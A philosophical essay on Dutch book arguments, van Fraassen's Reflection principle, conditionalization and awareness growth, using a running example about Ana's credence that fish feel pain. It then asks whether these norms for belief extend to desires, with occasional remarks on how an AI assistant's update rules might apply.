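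Now suppose Ana is thinking of subscribing to the fishing videos. In March, her credence in H is 0.6. She thinks there is an even chance that a month of videos will lower it to 0.2, and that otherwise it will stay where it is. She doesn't regard the videos as evidence about pain, so given that they will have this effect, she still puts H at 0.6. Reflection requires 0.2. The bookmaker proceeds almost exactly as before:

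1. In March, he sells her a $1 ticket on H for 60 cents, and promises a refund unless her credence in April is 0.2.
2. Also in March, he sells her a ticket for 20 cents that pays 40 cents if her credence in April is 0.2.
3. If her credence in April is 0.2, he buys a $1 ticket on H from her for 20 cents.

If the videos work, she loses 40 cents on the H tickets and makes 20 cents on the other. If they don't, she gets her 60 cents back and loses the 20 cents. Either way, she is 20 cents poorer.

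The only real difference from Lewis's argument is that a claim about Ana's own later credence has replaced the laboratory result, yet this conclusion is much harder to accept. Ana seems right to think that the videos' effect on her is no evidence about fish, and philosophers have described many similar cases involving drugs, forgetting and persuasive friends. Spohn (2023) regards it as well known that Reflection holds only under restrictions. In reply to his critics, van Fraassen (1995) gave a new argument, which doesn't rely on Dutch books, for a more general principle. But if the bets support a false principle here, it is unclear why anyone should trust them when they support conditionalization.

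### Incoherence and self-doubt

David Christensen answered that nobody should trust bets of this kind, because they show only that a person's earlier beliefs conflict with her later ones, which he argued is no worse than two people disagreeing. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, replies that a person's earlier and later selves have to fit together better than two strangers do, or she couldn't reason or make plans. Briggs therefore tries to keep the argument for conditionalization and reject the one for Reflection.

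The proposal depends on the difference between incoherence and self-doubt. Someone is incoherent if she believes both that fish feel pain and that they don't. If she only believes that she holds both of those beliefs, she is doubting herself, and she may be consistent about fish but wrong about what she believes.

Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt by checking how a person's actual bets would turn out in every possible situation, including those in which her credences would have led her to bet differently. The person is incoherent if the bets lose in every situation, and merely doubting herself if they lose only in situations where her credences would lead her to make them.

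Suppose the videos have no effect on Ana, so she has made only the first two bets and has lost 20 cents. If the videos had worked and fish do feel pain, those two bets would have made her 60 cents. Because the bets don't lose in every situation, by Briggs's test she was only doubting herself, which Briggs thinks can be entirely reasonable.

The argument for conditionalization seems open to the same reply. If the laboratory's repeat fails, Ana has again made only the first two bets, and they would have made her 30 cents if the repeat had succeeded and fish feel pain. Briggs rules out the situation in which the repeat succeeded by adopting Lewis's assumption that Ana can't be mistaken about her evidence. Once she has learned that the repeat failed, only situations in which it failed are relevant, and she loses in all of them.

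Briggs's distinction therefore depends on what counts as evidence, and Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, uses this to challenge the test. Suppose that in April, after the videos, someone offers Ana a bet on fish pain, and her response shows her whether her credence is 0.2. That fact is now part of her evidence, so Briggs's test must hold it fixed too. Her bets then lose in every relevant situation, and the test classifies her as incoherent. But the only change is that Ana will know a little more about herself, and it is hard to see how that could make her incoherent if she wasn't before.

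Mahtani reports that Briggs was willing to accept this result. On Briggs's view, a coherent person must be certain that she will conditionalize, so doing it by luck isn't enough. Mahtani thinks this standard is too strict. She imagines a chess spectator who hears from a reliable expert that one player can force checkmate in two moves. The spectator knows the rules, so she has enough information to work out which player it is. She quickly reaches the right answer but isn't quite certain of it. She fails Briggs's standard, yet it would be strange to call her incoherent. Mahtani concludes that the two betting arguments must "stand – or rather fall – together".

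According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettigrew argues that the bets don't support Reflection, because Reflection concerns a person's credences at one time and the bets are made at two different times. He attributes the fault to whatever update rule the person is using. The encyclopedia objects that a bookmaker can exploit someone who violates Reflection even if she hasn't adopted any rule.

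Simon Huttegger accepts that violating Reflection falls short of an ideal of consistency, but says it may be the most reasonable thing to do in bad circumstances. That seems about right for Ana. It would be best if the videos couldn't affect her beliefs about pain, but since they can, she should expect that effect and discount the beliefs that result.

### Does Ana know her own credence?

Rescorla agrees with Mahtani that Briggs's test fails, but he still thinks the two arguments differ. He objects to the third bet in the argument for Reflection, which the bookmaker must offer if and only if Ana's credence is 0.2. If her credence is 0.2 but the bookmaker thinks it is 0.6, he won't offer the bet, and Ana will be 60 cents ahead if fish feel pain. So Ana is certain to lose only if the bookmaker can't be wrong about her credence.

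A defender of Reflection could say that Ana surely knows her own credence, so it is fair for the bookmaker to know it too. Rescorla doubts that she knows it. People can't tell a credence of 0.2 from one very slightly lower, and they sometimes make larger mistakes. A defence lawyer may persuade himself that he thinks his client is probably innocent when he really thinks the opposite.

Rescorla also offers a more general result, for cases in which a person and a bookmaker become certain of the same evidence, which may be false. The bookmaker can still exploit anyone who plans to do something other than conditionalize. But he can't exploit a person who conditionalizes and obeys the laws of probability, even if she violates Reflection.

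This has an odd consequence when the evidence is about the person herself. Suppose Ana becomes certain in April that her credence in H is now 0.2. If she conditionalizes on that, her credence in H will be 0.6, because in March that was her credence in H given that her April credence would be 0.2. She is then certain that her credence is 0.2 when it is actually 0.6. When the bookmaker offers her 20 cents for a $1 ticket on H, she refuses to sell, because she thinks the ticket is worth 60 cents.

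Rescorla admits that this is a strange way to learn something, but his result covers ordinary evidence as well. He claims only that the argument for conditionalization can't be extended to Reflection, not that it succeeds. The bets might still work against someone who has perfect access to her own credences and regards a mistake about them as impossible, though Rescorla doesn't think such people exist. A program that stored its credences as numbers and could read them back would come closer to this than Ana does, though it should still allow for a fault in its memory. The argument may therefore have more force for some AI systems than for the people who use them.

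### Unstable opinions and unnoticed ones

In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) test the limits of the appeal to imperfect self-knowledge. They compare two people who violate Reflection in much the same way. Each gives a coin a 0.5 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, she will find out and her credence in heads will rise to 1, but if it lands tails, her credence will stay at 0.5. Her expected future credence in heads is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, although her present credence is 0.5.

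After tails, we would expect each person to notice that she is still unsure and work out that the coin landed tails. Neither does, for different reasons. The first has unstable opinions. She knows that her credence in heads is 0.5, but she now thinks the coin may have landed heads without her finding out, which she had earlier ruled out completely. The second can't introspect. Her credence in heads is also 0.5, but she doesn't know this and thinks there is an even chance that she is certain of heads.

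A bookmaker can exploit the unstable person with two bets that he fixes in advance, one for before the toss and one for after:

| | Heads, and she finds out | Heads, and she doesn't find out | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | −1 | −100 | +2 |
| Second bet | 0 | +7 | −3 |
| Total | −1 | −93 | −1 |

Before the toss, she gives no credence to the middle column, so the first bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. After tails, she thinks the middle and right columns are equally likely, so the second bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 3 = 2. If she learns the coin landed heads, the second bet makes no difference to her. She accepts both bets and loses whatever happens.

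No fixed set of bets can guarantee a loss for the person who can't introspect. A bookmaker can exploit her only if he can respond to what she does. Suppose she must post a price each day at which she will buy or sell $1 tickets on heads. Today he buys one from her for 50 cents. If she posts a price of $1 tomorrow, he does nothing and collects his dollar. If she posts 50 cents, he knows the coin landed tails, and he sells her two worthless tickets at that price. She loses 50 cents in both cases.

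But she can see the price as well as he can. If she knows that she would post 50 cents only after tails, she can infer that the result was tails just before she posts that price, and she then stops violating Reflection. So the bookmaker profits only if she ignores something she is in a position to know.

The violation can last without this fault only if her actions don't reliably reflect her credences. Zollman and Dorst think that is plausible for real people, whose choices are noisy. But noise also makes it unclear what counts as a sure loss. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails is incoherent, yet if her choices are noisy, she will sometimes refuse one of the bets that together would guarantee her a loss. Zollman and Dorst suggest looking at the credences behind the noisy choices, but they leave open how much a bookmaker should be allowed to know about them.

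They also show that obeying Reflection can make a person worse off. The woman who can't introspect could obey it by ignoring the news whenever the coin lands heads, so that she always stays at 0.5. Suppose someone will offer her a bet tomorrow that wins $1 on heads and loses $2 on tails. If she heeds the news, she will accept the bet only when the coin has landed heads, which gives her an expected gain of 50 cents. If she ignores the news, she will always refuse the bet and gain nothing.

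Ana is more like the unstable person. In April, she will probably know that she has stopped worrying about fish pain. In March, she is sure that the videos carry no information about fish pain, but she expects that they may change her mind anyway. That foreseen change lets the bookmaker make money from her. To fix this, she would do better not to subscribe than to decide in March to trust whatever the videos lead her to think.

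### What a sure loss shows

These arguments don't show that Ana will lose money. She can refuse to bet, and she will probably never meet a bookmaker who knows her plans. Briggs notes that some philosophers think people would foresee the whole series of bets and turn down the first one, though Briggs finds Skyrms's reply compelling. And because Ana thinks each bet is fair, she would take either side of it, so a bookmaker could reverse Lewis's bets and guarantee her a profit of 10 cents.

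Alan Hájek used this symmetry to construct a "Czech Book" argument, which seems to show that people ought to break the laws of probability. He avoids that conclusion by assuming that people also accept bets they think are better than fair. Then anyone can be offered bets that guarantee a profit. If Ana's credence is 0.6 in H and 0.4 in not-H, she will pay 50 cents for a $1 ticket on H and 30 cents for one on not-H, and she will make 20 cents whether or not H is true. But only people who break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss.

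A certain loss isn't always a sign of bad reasoning, either. When Ana's credence that 8,051 is prime was 0.11, someone who knew its factors could have sold her a ticket for 11 cents that pays $1 if the number is prime. The ticket could never have paid out, but she couldn't have known this until she had factored the number. Rescorla therefore counts a loss as sure only if it occurs in every situation that is possible from the person's point of view.

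Lewis's bets reveal a conflict between two of Ana's own valuations. In March, she values a ticket on H at 80 cents if the repeat succeeds, yet she plans to sell it for 60 cents in that case, even though she will have learned nothing else. Holding both valuations at once would be close to a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious about plans, because 0.6 is a credence Ana expects to have, not one she has now.

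The conflict also doesn't show which number is wrong. Ana could avoid a sure loss by planning to move to 0.8, or by deciding that 0.8 was too high and lowering her conditional credence to 0.6. She would also avoid one if she started the year almost certain that fish feel nothing and conditionalized from then on. Someone can avoid a sure loss despite a very bad starting point, and if she conditionalizes, that starting point will keep affecting what she concludes from new evidence.

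The betting arguments therefore give the fixed-rule view only limited support, even for beliefs. They don't count against Ana's change of mind in June, because she had no plan for it.

An assistant's designers, by contrast, may well write its update rule in advance and specify the inputs it can receive, so the argument applies fairly directly to the assistant's credences. These include its credences about what Ana values, which is a matter of fact. It doesn't follow that Ana should revise the values themselves by the same rule. Lewis's bookmaker can settle a bet on a laboratory result, but he would have no agreed way to settle one on whether eating fish is wrong.

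## Cases where following the rule or trusting one's later judgment goes wrong

Even on factual questions, a person who always conditionalizes, or always defers to her later credences, will sometimes go wrong. She may foresee that something will corrupt her judgment or make her forget what she knows. Or she may be thinking well when evidence or a new idea changes her view in a way that none of her earlier credences accounted for. The standard examples all concern beliefs. Similar things happen to people's values, but extending the examples to values is only an analogy, because it assumes that wanting can go wrong in much the same way as believing.

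### Foreseen corruption

David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose Ana is certain that she will take it tonight. Reflection then requires her to be 99% confident now, while sober, that she can fly. But the fact that a drug will make her believe something is no evidence that it is true.

*Diachronic Rationality* (Maher 1992) gives a more ordinary example. A man is sure that he can't drive safely after ten drinks, and that after ten drinks he would think he could. If he knows he will have ten drinks tonight, Reflection requires him to be certain now that he will be able to drive safely afterwards. The drinking might not be voluntary, so the problem remains even if a rational person wouldn't choose to drink that much.

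A defender of Reflection could say that the drunk man would be a different person, so the sober man has no later credence of his own to defer to. Maher calls this a desperate move, since nobody seriously believes that ten drinks would end their existence. Van Fraassen appealed to integrity instead. He compared someone who won't stand behind her future credences to someone who says that if she promised to marry you, she still might not do it. Maher thinks she is more like someone who says she would be foolish to decide to marry you, which she can think while still keeping every promise she makes.

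Maher also shows that Reflection would sometimes require people to take mind-altering drugs. Suppose someone offers Ana a bet on a coin toss that pays $1 if she calls it correctly and costs her $2 if she doesn't. She would lose 50 cents on average, so she declines. But suppose she could take a harmless drug before betting that would make her certain of heads or certain of tails, though she can't predict which. If she obeyed Reflection, she would be sure now that any bet she made after taking the drug would win, so she would take the drug to earn a dollar. In fact, taking the drug and betting is no better than calling the toss at random.

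Maher concludes that Reflection captures what it is to regard a change of mind as learning, but that rationality doesn't require it. If Ana believed that a friendly genie would make the coin match whatever the drug made her think, taking the drug would be a way of learning the result. If she expected a smooth talker with no idea about the coin to convince her of heads, talking to him wouldn't be a way of learning it. Her fishing videos don't count as learning for the same reason. Maher adds that, under suitable conditions, it is irrational to go through with a change one doesn't regard as learning.

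His test, like the standard against predictable drift, misses manipulation that people don't expect. A new recruit who trusts a cult, for example, will see its lessons as learning.

Under Briggs's qualified Reflection, Ana must defer to her later credences only if she is certain that she will conditionalize and that whatever she takes as evidence will be true. This principle follows from the laws of probability, given a few idealising assumptions, such as that she knows her own credences. It doesn't apply to the flying drug. If the drug disrupts her reasoning, she won't be conditionalizing, and if it makes her hallucinate good evidence that she can fly, her evidence will be false.

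Hardly anyone is certain of both things, so Briggs also gives a formula for people who expect to fall short:

P_now(H | P_later(H) = r) = r − D,

where D is how far Ana expects r to exceed the credence that true evidence would support. Suppose she is 90% sure that her friend Persi, a magician, knows how a coin landed. She also knows that he is so persuasive that she will be certain of whatever he tells her. If he doesn't know, he will guess and be right half the time. When he says heads, he is therefore right with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. So D is 0.05, and given that she will later be certain of heads, she should now be 95% confident of it. With the flying drug, D is so large that her present credence doesn't change at all.

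Briggs's formula follows from the probability calculus alone, so it can't conflict with anything Ana coherently believes, but she also can't use it to work out how far she will go wrong. One of Briggs's examples shows how much depends on that estimate. An agnostic is thinking of enrolling at a university where all the professors think people may choose what to believe, and expects to come out believing in God. The student should discount the later belief if the university would ruin their standards of evidence, and defer to it if the university would teach them to notice a kind of evidence they had been missing, though the university might do some of both.

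Reflection sometimes holds up better than it first appears to. Luc Bovens described a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has made a great discovery, but knows that most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs argues that if she expects the later evidence to be true and not misleading, she has a reason to doubt her hypothesis even before that evidence arrives.

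Addiction raises a similar problem for values. A patient about to start taking opioids after surgery might expect to want them for their own sake in three months. If he had to value things now as he expects to value them later, he would already have to value the drug for more than pain relief, which seems as misguided as trusting the drunk driver. But the analogy is imperfect, because to correct for the distortion as Briggs does, the patient would need to know how strong a desire for opioids ought to be, and nothing could show him that in the way a crash could show that the driver was wrong.

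### Forgetting, and the threat of it

In a version of William Talbott's example, Ana is eating spaghetti for dinner. She expects to forget this within a year, but she will still remember that she has spaghetti about one evening in ten, so her credence that she ate it tonight will then be 0.1. Reflection requires her to lower her current credence to 0.1, even though the plate is in front of her. Qualified Reflection doesn't, because she knows that forgetting isn't conditionalizing.

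It is less clear what Ana should believe next year. Conditionalization can never lower a credence of 1, so if she follows it strictly, she must stay certain of a dinner she no longer remembers. A credence of 0.1 seems much more sensible. A defender of the rule can say that forgetting is a lapse, and that the rule describes people without lapses.

Frank Arntzenius's example of Shangri-La is harder to answer in that way. Monks toss a fair coin to decide how a traveller will reach the city. If it lands heads, he goes through the mountains. If it lands tails, he goes by sea, and the monks then replace his memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. The coin lands heads, and on the mountain path he is certain of his route. Nobody alters his memory when he arrives. But he would have the same memories if he had come by sea, so it seems his credence that he came through the mountains should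 drop to 1/2.

This traveller hasn't forgotten anything, and he knew about the monks' arrangement from the start. On the path, he can see the mountains but knows that his credence in having taken the mountain route will soon be 1/2, so he violates Reflection, though not the qualified version. A bookmaker could exploit him by selling him a ticket on the path for 99 cents that pays $1 if he took the mountain route, then buying it back in the city for 50 cents.

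One repair is to stop deriving today's credences from yesterday's. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, surveys proposals on which a person's credences at any time should come from a single initial prior, or "ur-prior", conditional on all the evidence she has at that time:

P_now(H) = P_initial(H | evidence she has now).

On the path, the traveller's evidence includes the sight of the mountains, so his credence in the mountain route is 1. In the city, his evidence may be only that he has memories of mountains. He would have these memories whichever way the coin landed, so his credence returns to 1/2. Similarly, Ana's evidence no longer includes the spaghetti, so her credence is 0.1. *Person moments make sense of anthropics* also denies that Arntzenius's cases require anyone to depart from conditionalizing on evidence.

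The answer of 1/2 depends on what counts as evidence. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is whatever she knows. On this view, if the traveller still knows his route from genuine memory, he can stay certain of it in the city, even though someone deceived by the monks would feel just as certain.

Meacham first argues that the repair lets people correct their mistakes. Suppose the videos have lowered Ana's credence in fish pain from 0.6 to 0.2, and she then hears that the second laboratory has successfully repeated the painkiller experiment. By her March credences, success was 2/3 likely if fish feel pain and 1/4 likely if they don't. Conditionalizing on the success moves her to 0.4 if she starts from 0.2, and to 0.8 if she starts from 0.6. Applying conditionalization to every stretch of time would require her to do both. Under the initial-prior rule, she should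 move to 0.8, because the videos were never evidence about pain.

This result favours the fixed-rule view about beliefs. Ana's credences could go astray for months while the standard for correcting them stayed the same. But people who use this rule disagree about what the initial prior is. It could be the credences Ana started with, the credences anyone should have without evidence, or her own standards for weighing evidence. Meacham finds one version of the last idea especially promising. If the videos changed Ana's standards as well as her credences, a prior based on those standards might not lead her back to 0.8.

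In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden thinks that, for questions of rationality, the relation between a person's earlier and later selves is not importantly different from the relation between two people. He would replace conditionalization with a norm about a person's current evidence, and Reflection with deference to experts. Ana in March should then defer to Ana in April only if the later Ana is more of an expert, as she would with anyone else. Spohn keeps a special link between a person's earlier and later selves, and adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other changes for the worse. If Ana finds a note about the spaghetti in her own handwriting, it seems natural for her to trust her earlier self.

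People also forget the reasons for their values. At sixty, Ana might still refuse to eat eel without remembering why she gave it up at thirty. If values needed support from her current reasons, as beliefs do under the initial-prior rule, her refusal would be a leftover habit, and her assistant could start ordering eel. She might instead trust that her younger self had a good reason, as with the note about the spaghetti. But the note records a fact that stays true whatever she later remembers, and her reason for giving up eel might be one she would no longer care about. In that case, even a complete record of the reason wouldn't show that the assistant should keep following it.

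### Evidence that changes what other evidence shows

Rigidity can cause trouble even when a person has forgotten nothing and has not been drugged. Jonathan Weisberg raised the problem in 2009, and Gallow's *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence* illustrates it with a woman called Sabeen. She sees what looks like a red cube and comes to believe that it is red. Then she notices a trick light overhead that can make an object appear any colour. She should go back to having no opinion about the cube's colour.

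Before she looked at the cube, Sabeen thought its colour was independent of the type of lighting. A coin toss might have settled one and a die roll the other. Conditionalizing on "the cube is red" can't make them dependent, because once a claim is certain, it stays certain whatever else she learns. Jeffrey conditioning doesn't help if experience directly changes only her credence in "red". If experience raises that credence to 0.95, it will still be 0.95 after she discovers the trick light.

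Weisberg argues that defenders of these rules must either give them up or deny that later discoveries can undermine what people learn directly from experience. One reply is that Sabeen updated on the wrong claim, because her evidence was only that the cube looked red. Suppose she began with a credence of 0.9 that the lighting was normal and thought the cube was equally likely to be red or green. Suppose also that under the trick light, a cube of either colour is equally likely to look red or green.

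| Possibility | Before looking | After learning "it is red" | After learning "it looks red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light, red cube | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Normal light, green cube | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Trick light, red cube | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Trick light, green cube | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Credence in red if she then finds a trick light | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

The last column, which comes from ordinary conditionalization, gives the right answer. Gallow replies that the same problem then arises at another point. Sabeen might later learn that a rogue neuroscientist has given her a drug that makes her a poor judge of how things look to her. Before she looked, learning whether she had taken the drug would not have changed her expectations about how the cube would look, but after she has looked, learning that she took it gives her a reason to doubt that the cube looked red at all.

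Gallow's solution is to treat an experience as evidence with conditions attached. If the light is normal, Sabeen has learned that the cube is red, and if it is a trick light, she has learned nothing about the cube's colour. This differs from learning the single claim "if the light is normal, the cube is red". Conditionalizing on that claim would remove only the second row of the table and raise her credence in a trick light from 0.10 to 0.18, though a red cube is no reason to suspect a trick light.

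Others defend the standard rules. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, argues that Weisberg applied Jeffrey conditioning to a set of possibilities for which rigidity clearly fails, and that the method works on a suitable set. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, denies that there is a problem. The philosopher Brian Miller says that conditionalization is only one part of how people learn from perception, and that the other part can make independent claims dependent.

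Wagner's reply seems right about the formula, because Jeffrey conditioning can produce the last column if Sabeen divides the possibilities into the four rows above. But she would have to supply all four numbers herself, and Jeffrey thought that amounted to starting over.

The initial-prior rule solves part of her problem. Once she discovers the trick light, she can drop "the cube is red" from her evidence, and her credence in red returns to 0.5. But until then, if she counts that claim as evidence, she will be certain that the cube is red even supposing the light is a trick. Someone could then sell her an overpriced bet on red that applies only if the light is a trick.

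A moral intuition can lose its support in a similar way. Suppose Ana feels strongly that eating octopus is wrong, and later realises that the feeling came from a film she saw as a child. Whether she had seen the film was irrelevant to the ethics of eating octopus before she had the feeling, but now it may be a reason to trust the feeling less. Her assistant could make the same adjustment only if it had recorded where her objection came from.

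The analogy with the trick light is only partial, because people know what normal lighting is and can carry the cube to a window, but they don't agree on what conditions are normal for moral intuitions, which are all shaped by something. The film was something like a trick light if it moved Ana with sad music that would have worked for any animal, but if it showed her an octopus nursing an injured arm, it may have helped her see something she had missed.

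### Learning how a claim is true

In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) argues that rigidity fails much more often than this. A claim can usually be true in several ways, and people who learn that it is true often pick up hints about which way. In his main example, Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a coin. Suppose Ana has bet that all three coins will land heads, and then learns that at least one of Al's and Betty's coins landed heads. How confident should she be of winning?

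That depends on how she found out. In one version, both coins disappear behind a curtain, and she reads on a sign that they didn't both land tails. In another, she sees the left coin land heads before the curtain hides the right one, but she can't tell which coin is whose. In a third, she twice glimpses a coin lying heads up, and it may be the same coin both times. From how the coins looked, she thinks each has a 3/4 chance of being one she saw.

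| How Ana finds out | Al's and Betty's both landed heads | All three landed heads |
|---|---|---|
| Before any news | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| A sign | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| She sees one coin | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two glimpses | 3/4 | 3/8 |

With the sign, both coins landed heads in one of the three equally likely combinations that remain. When Ana sees one coin, the hidden one is as likely to be heads as tails. With two glimpses, there is a 1/2 chance that she has seen both coins. Otherwise one is hidden, so the chance that both landed heads is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

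In all three versions, Ana has become certain that at least one of the two coins landed heads. Rigidity requires her credence that both landed heads, given that at least one did, to stay at 1/3, and it does so only in the version with the sign.

The standard reply is that Ana should conditionalize on everything she has learned, which in the second version includes the more specific fact that the coin on the left landed heads. Doing so gives the correct answer, 1/2. Yablo grants that nothing is definitively wrong with this, but he objects that people tend to find the right description of the evidence only after they know which answer they want. If Ana glimpsed a coin twice, the description would have to cover how each glimpse looked and how far apart they came, and she would have needed credences in advance about what those details would show.

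This is more convincing for the two glimpses than for the single coin, because "the coin on the left landed heads" is easy to state. A defender of conditionalization could also restrict the rule to news that carries no hint about how it is true. Yablo answers that Ana would have to know which credences the news supports before she could check for such hints, so the restriction amounts to using the rule except when it gives the wrong result.

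Yablo would have Ana weight each thing she might have seen by its probability and average the credences that result. In the second version, there is a 1/2 chance that she saw Al's coin, and if she didn't, his coin is still 50% likely to be heads, so her credence in heads for Al is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. This is close to Jeffrey conditioning, and it keeps a kind of rigidity with respect to what she saw. A fixed-rule theorist could therefore probably accept these examples by describing the inputs more finely. But the rule would then need inputs that Ana recognises only when they arrive, so she couldn't use it in March to work out what she should think in June.

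### Ideas that nobody had in advance

Sometimes even a very detailed description of the inputs isn't enough, because a person comes to consider something she had never thought of, which is called awareness growth. The new idea may add a possibility to her list or split an old one into parts. She had no earlier credence in it, not even zero, so she has nothing to conditionalize with.

Suppose that in Ana's experience, a quarter of the fish at her local shop are line-caught and the rest are trawled. She thinks that 90% of line-caught fish are free of bruises, but only 10% of trawled fish are. When she sees an unbruised fish, her credence is 0.75 that it was line-caught and 0.25 that it was trawled. Then she hears for the first time that people farm fish. How should she revise her credences to include this possibility?

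The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that Ana keep the ratio between her old credences. If she gives fish farming a credence of 0.2, her credences in the other two possibilities become 0.6 and 0.2, which are still three to one. They call this reverse Bayesianism. If Ana later rules out farming and conditionalizes, she gets her original 0.75 and 0.25 back. The proposal doesn't determine how much credence the new possibility should get, but it prevents a new idea from changing comparisons unrelated to it.

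Some new ideas do bear on the old comparisons, though. Suppose Ana next hears of trawlers that bring fish up gently in a tube of water, so that 90% of their catch is unbruised too. If she thinks half of the trawled fish in the shop come from such boats, then half of all trawled fish will be unbruised, and her credence that this one is line-caught should fall to

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.375.

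(This leaves farming aside.) The ratio of line-caught to trawled has gone from three to one to three to five.

A defender of reverse Bayesianism can say that Ana first became aware of a new kind of trawler and then reassessed her evidence about bruises, and that the principle applies only to the first step. That may be right, but it makes the principle less useful, because new ideas often matter because they show that old evidence was weaker than it seemed.

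Ana could try to prepare by reserving some credence for "something I haven't thought of". But she would have no idea how likely an unbruised fish would be if the explanation were something she hadn't thought of. When a new idea turned up, she would still have to decide how much of the reserved credence to give it.

Qualified Reflection isn't much help either, since it assumes that Ana can list in advance everything she might learn. Meacham counts learning about new theories among the problems that might lead someone to adopt an initial prior. If that prior consists of the credences Ana started with, it doesn't solve the problem, because it contains nothing about fish farms or tube trawlers. If it consists of standards that settle how far any evidence supports any hypothesis, including hypotheses she hasn't thought of, then it already determined what her credence should be. That would be a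 very strong version of the fixed-rule view, and neither Ana nor her assistant could write the rule down.

Moral thinking seems to depend heavily on new ideas. In *Bayesian Variations*, Vallinder (2018) argues that credences in moral claims can accommodate reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together, but only if people can become aware of claims they had never entertained. For example, Ana might start from the principle that it is wrong to cause pain for pleasure, notice that she has no objection to tattoos, and then think for the first time of a principle about causing pain to those who can't agree to it. She can't have reached this new principle by conditionalizing, because she had no earlier credence in it.

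Vallinder says that the rational constraints on awareness growth are much weaker than those on conditionalization or Jeffrey conditioning. If so, the constraints on someone seeking reflective equilibrium are correspondingly weaker. This argument supports the open-revision view more directly than the examples about coins and coloured cubes, because it is about moral judgments. But it treats those judgments as beliefs that can be true or false and doesn't show that the same holds for what people want.

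New moral concepts also seem to change what people want. Activists in the United States coined the term "sexual harassment" in the mid-1970s. Before then, a woman who left a job because of her boss's advances might have thought of them as flirting that went too far, or as a private misfortune. With the new concept, she could see them as a wrong that other women also suffered, and she might come to want rules against such advances more than a quiet life.

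The new concept could change how she ranks her old options, including how much a friendly office matters to her compared with a well-regulated one. By analogy with reverse Bayesianism, one might instead expect her to fit the concept in and otherwise rank those options as before. Another woman might start with the same values, learn the term on the same day and draw the line somewhere else. If the constraints on values are as weak as Vallinder thinks they are on moral beliefs, neither woman has necessarily made a mistake.

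## Whether arguments about belief carry over to values

An experiment can settle a bet on whether fish feel pain, but philosophers dispute whether values can be correct or incorrect in the same way. Some think "eating fish is wrong" is true or false like any other claim, though much harder to check. Others think that how much Ana minds a fish's suffering isn't an estimate of anything, so it can't be too high or too low.

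Values are also harder to compare over time. A credence of 0.6 means the same in March as in September, because certainty of truth and certainty of falsehood fix the two ends of the scale. Desirability has no fixed ends, so if Ana scores a fish dinner at +2 in January and +4 in September, she may want it more, or she may just be using a different scale. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, takes no side on whether such comparisons make sense. He requires only that some way of scaling a person's desirabilities satisfy his principle at all times.

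Even so, part of the argument about beliefs may carry over to values. The bookmaker made money because Ana valued the same betting ticket at different prices on different days, and she can do the same with a dinner.

### Two reflection principles for desire

Write D₁(A) for the desirability of A to Ana now, and D₂(A) for its desirability to her at some later time. Reflection has two natural counterparts for desire. One is conditional:

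D₁(A | D₂(A) = x) = x.

On the supposition that she will later value A at x, Ana should value it at x now. The other, which Arntzenius calls Desire Reflection, uses an average:

D₁(A) = Σ x × P₁(D₂(A) = x).

Here, the present desirability of A must equal its expected future desirability. Like Reflection, both principles need an exception for changes caused by drugs or blows to the head.

Neither principle forbids changes of taste. Arntzenius allows that someone may prefer bananas today and know that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. He objects only if she now wants a banana for tomorrow's lunch but knows that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that same lunch.

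He needs only a weaker principle, that learning from evidence should never by itself make a person violate Desire Reflection. To support it, he imagines a friend who shares your initial credences and your utilities, learns something he isn't allowed to pass on, and can only advise you what to do. You should surely take the friend's advice, and a later self who has merely learned more seems to deserve the same trust. This argument is about how beliefs affect desires. It applies to Ana's change in March but not to a change in how much she minds suffering, because then her later self would no longer share her basic utilities.

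Wolfgang Schwarz's post *Desire Reflection* (2008) shows that even the weaker principle is too strong. Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1, which gives her a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy it, an administrative error still gives her a 0.01% chance of the same prize. Suppose she leaves the purchase to someone else, never hears whether he made it, and later learns only whether she won.

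| | Desirability before the draw | After learning that she won | After learning that she lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the ticket | $499 | $999 | −$1 |
| Not buying it | $0.10 | $1,000 | $0 |

Buying is obviously the better choice, yet Mary can be certain that she will later hope she didn't buy, because once she knows the result, only the dollar is left to care about. If she is confident that the purchase will go ahead, she expects not buying to be worth about 0.5 × $1,000 = $500 to her later, although it is worth 10 cents now. So she has violated the averaging principle without making a mistake.

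The conditional principle still holds. Mary will later value not buying at $1,000 only if she wins, and at zero only if she loses. Winning without a ticket is already worth $1,000 to her, and losing without one is already worth zero.

The averaging principle uses the wrong weights. To recover today's value of not buying a ticket, Mary has to weight the later values by how likely each is if she doesn't buy one, which gives 0.0001 × $1,000 + 0.9999 × $0 = $0.10. The principle instead weights them by her overall chance of winning, which is high only because she will probably have a ticket.

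Someone might reply that Mary won't regret buying, because if she wins, she almost certainly had a ticket and would almost certainly have lost without it. Arntzenius shows that a causal measure of desirability, based on what an act would bring about, satisfies his principle as long as the description of the causal situation determines the outcome of each act. So the lottery refutes the averaging principle for Jeffrey's desirability, which measures how welcome a piece of news would be, but not for every way of valuing acts.

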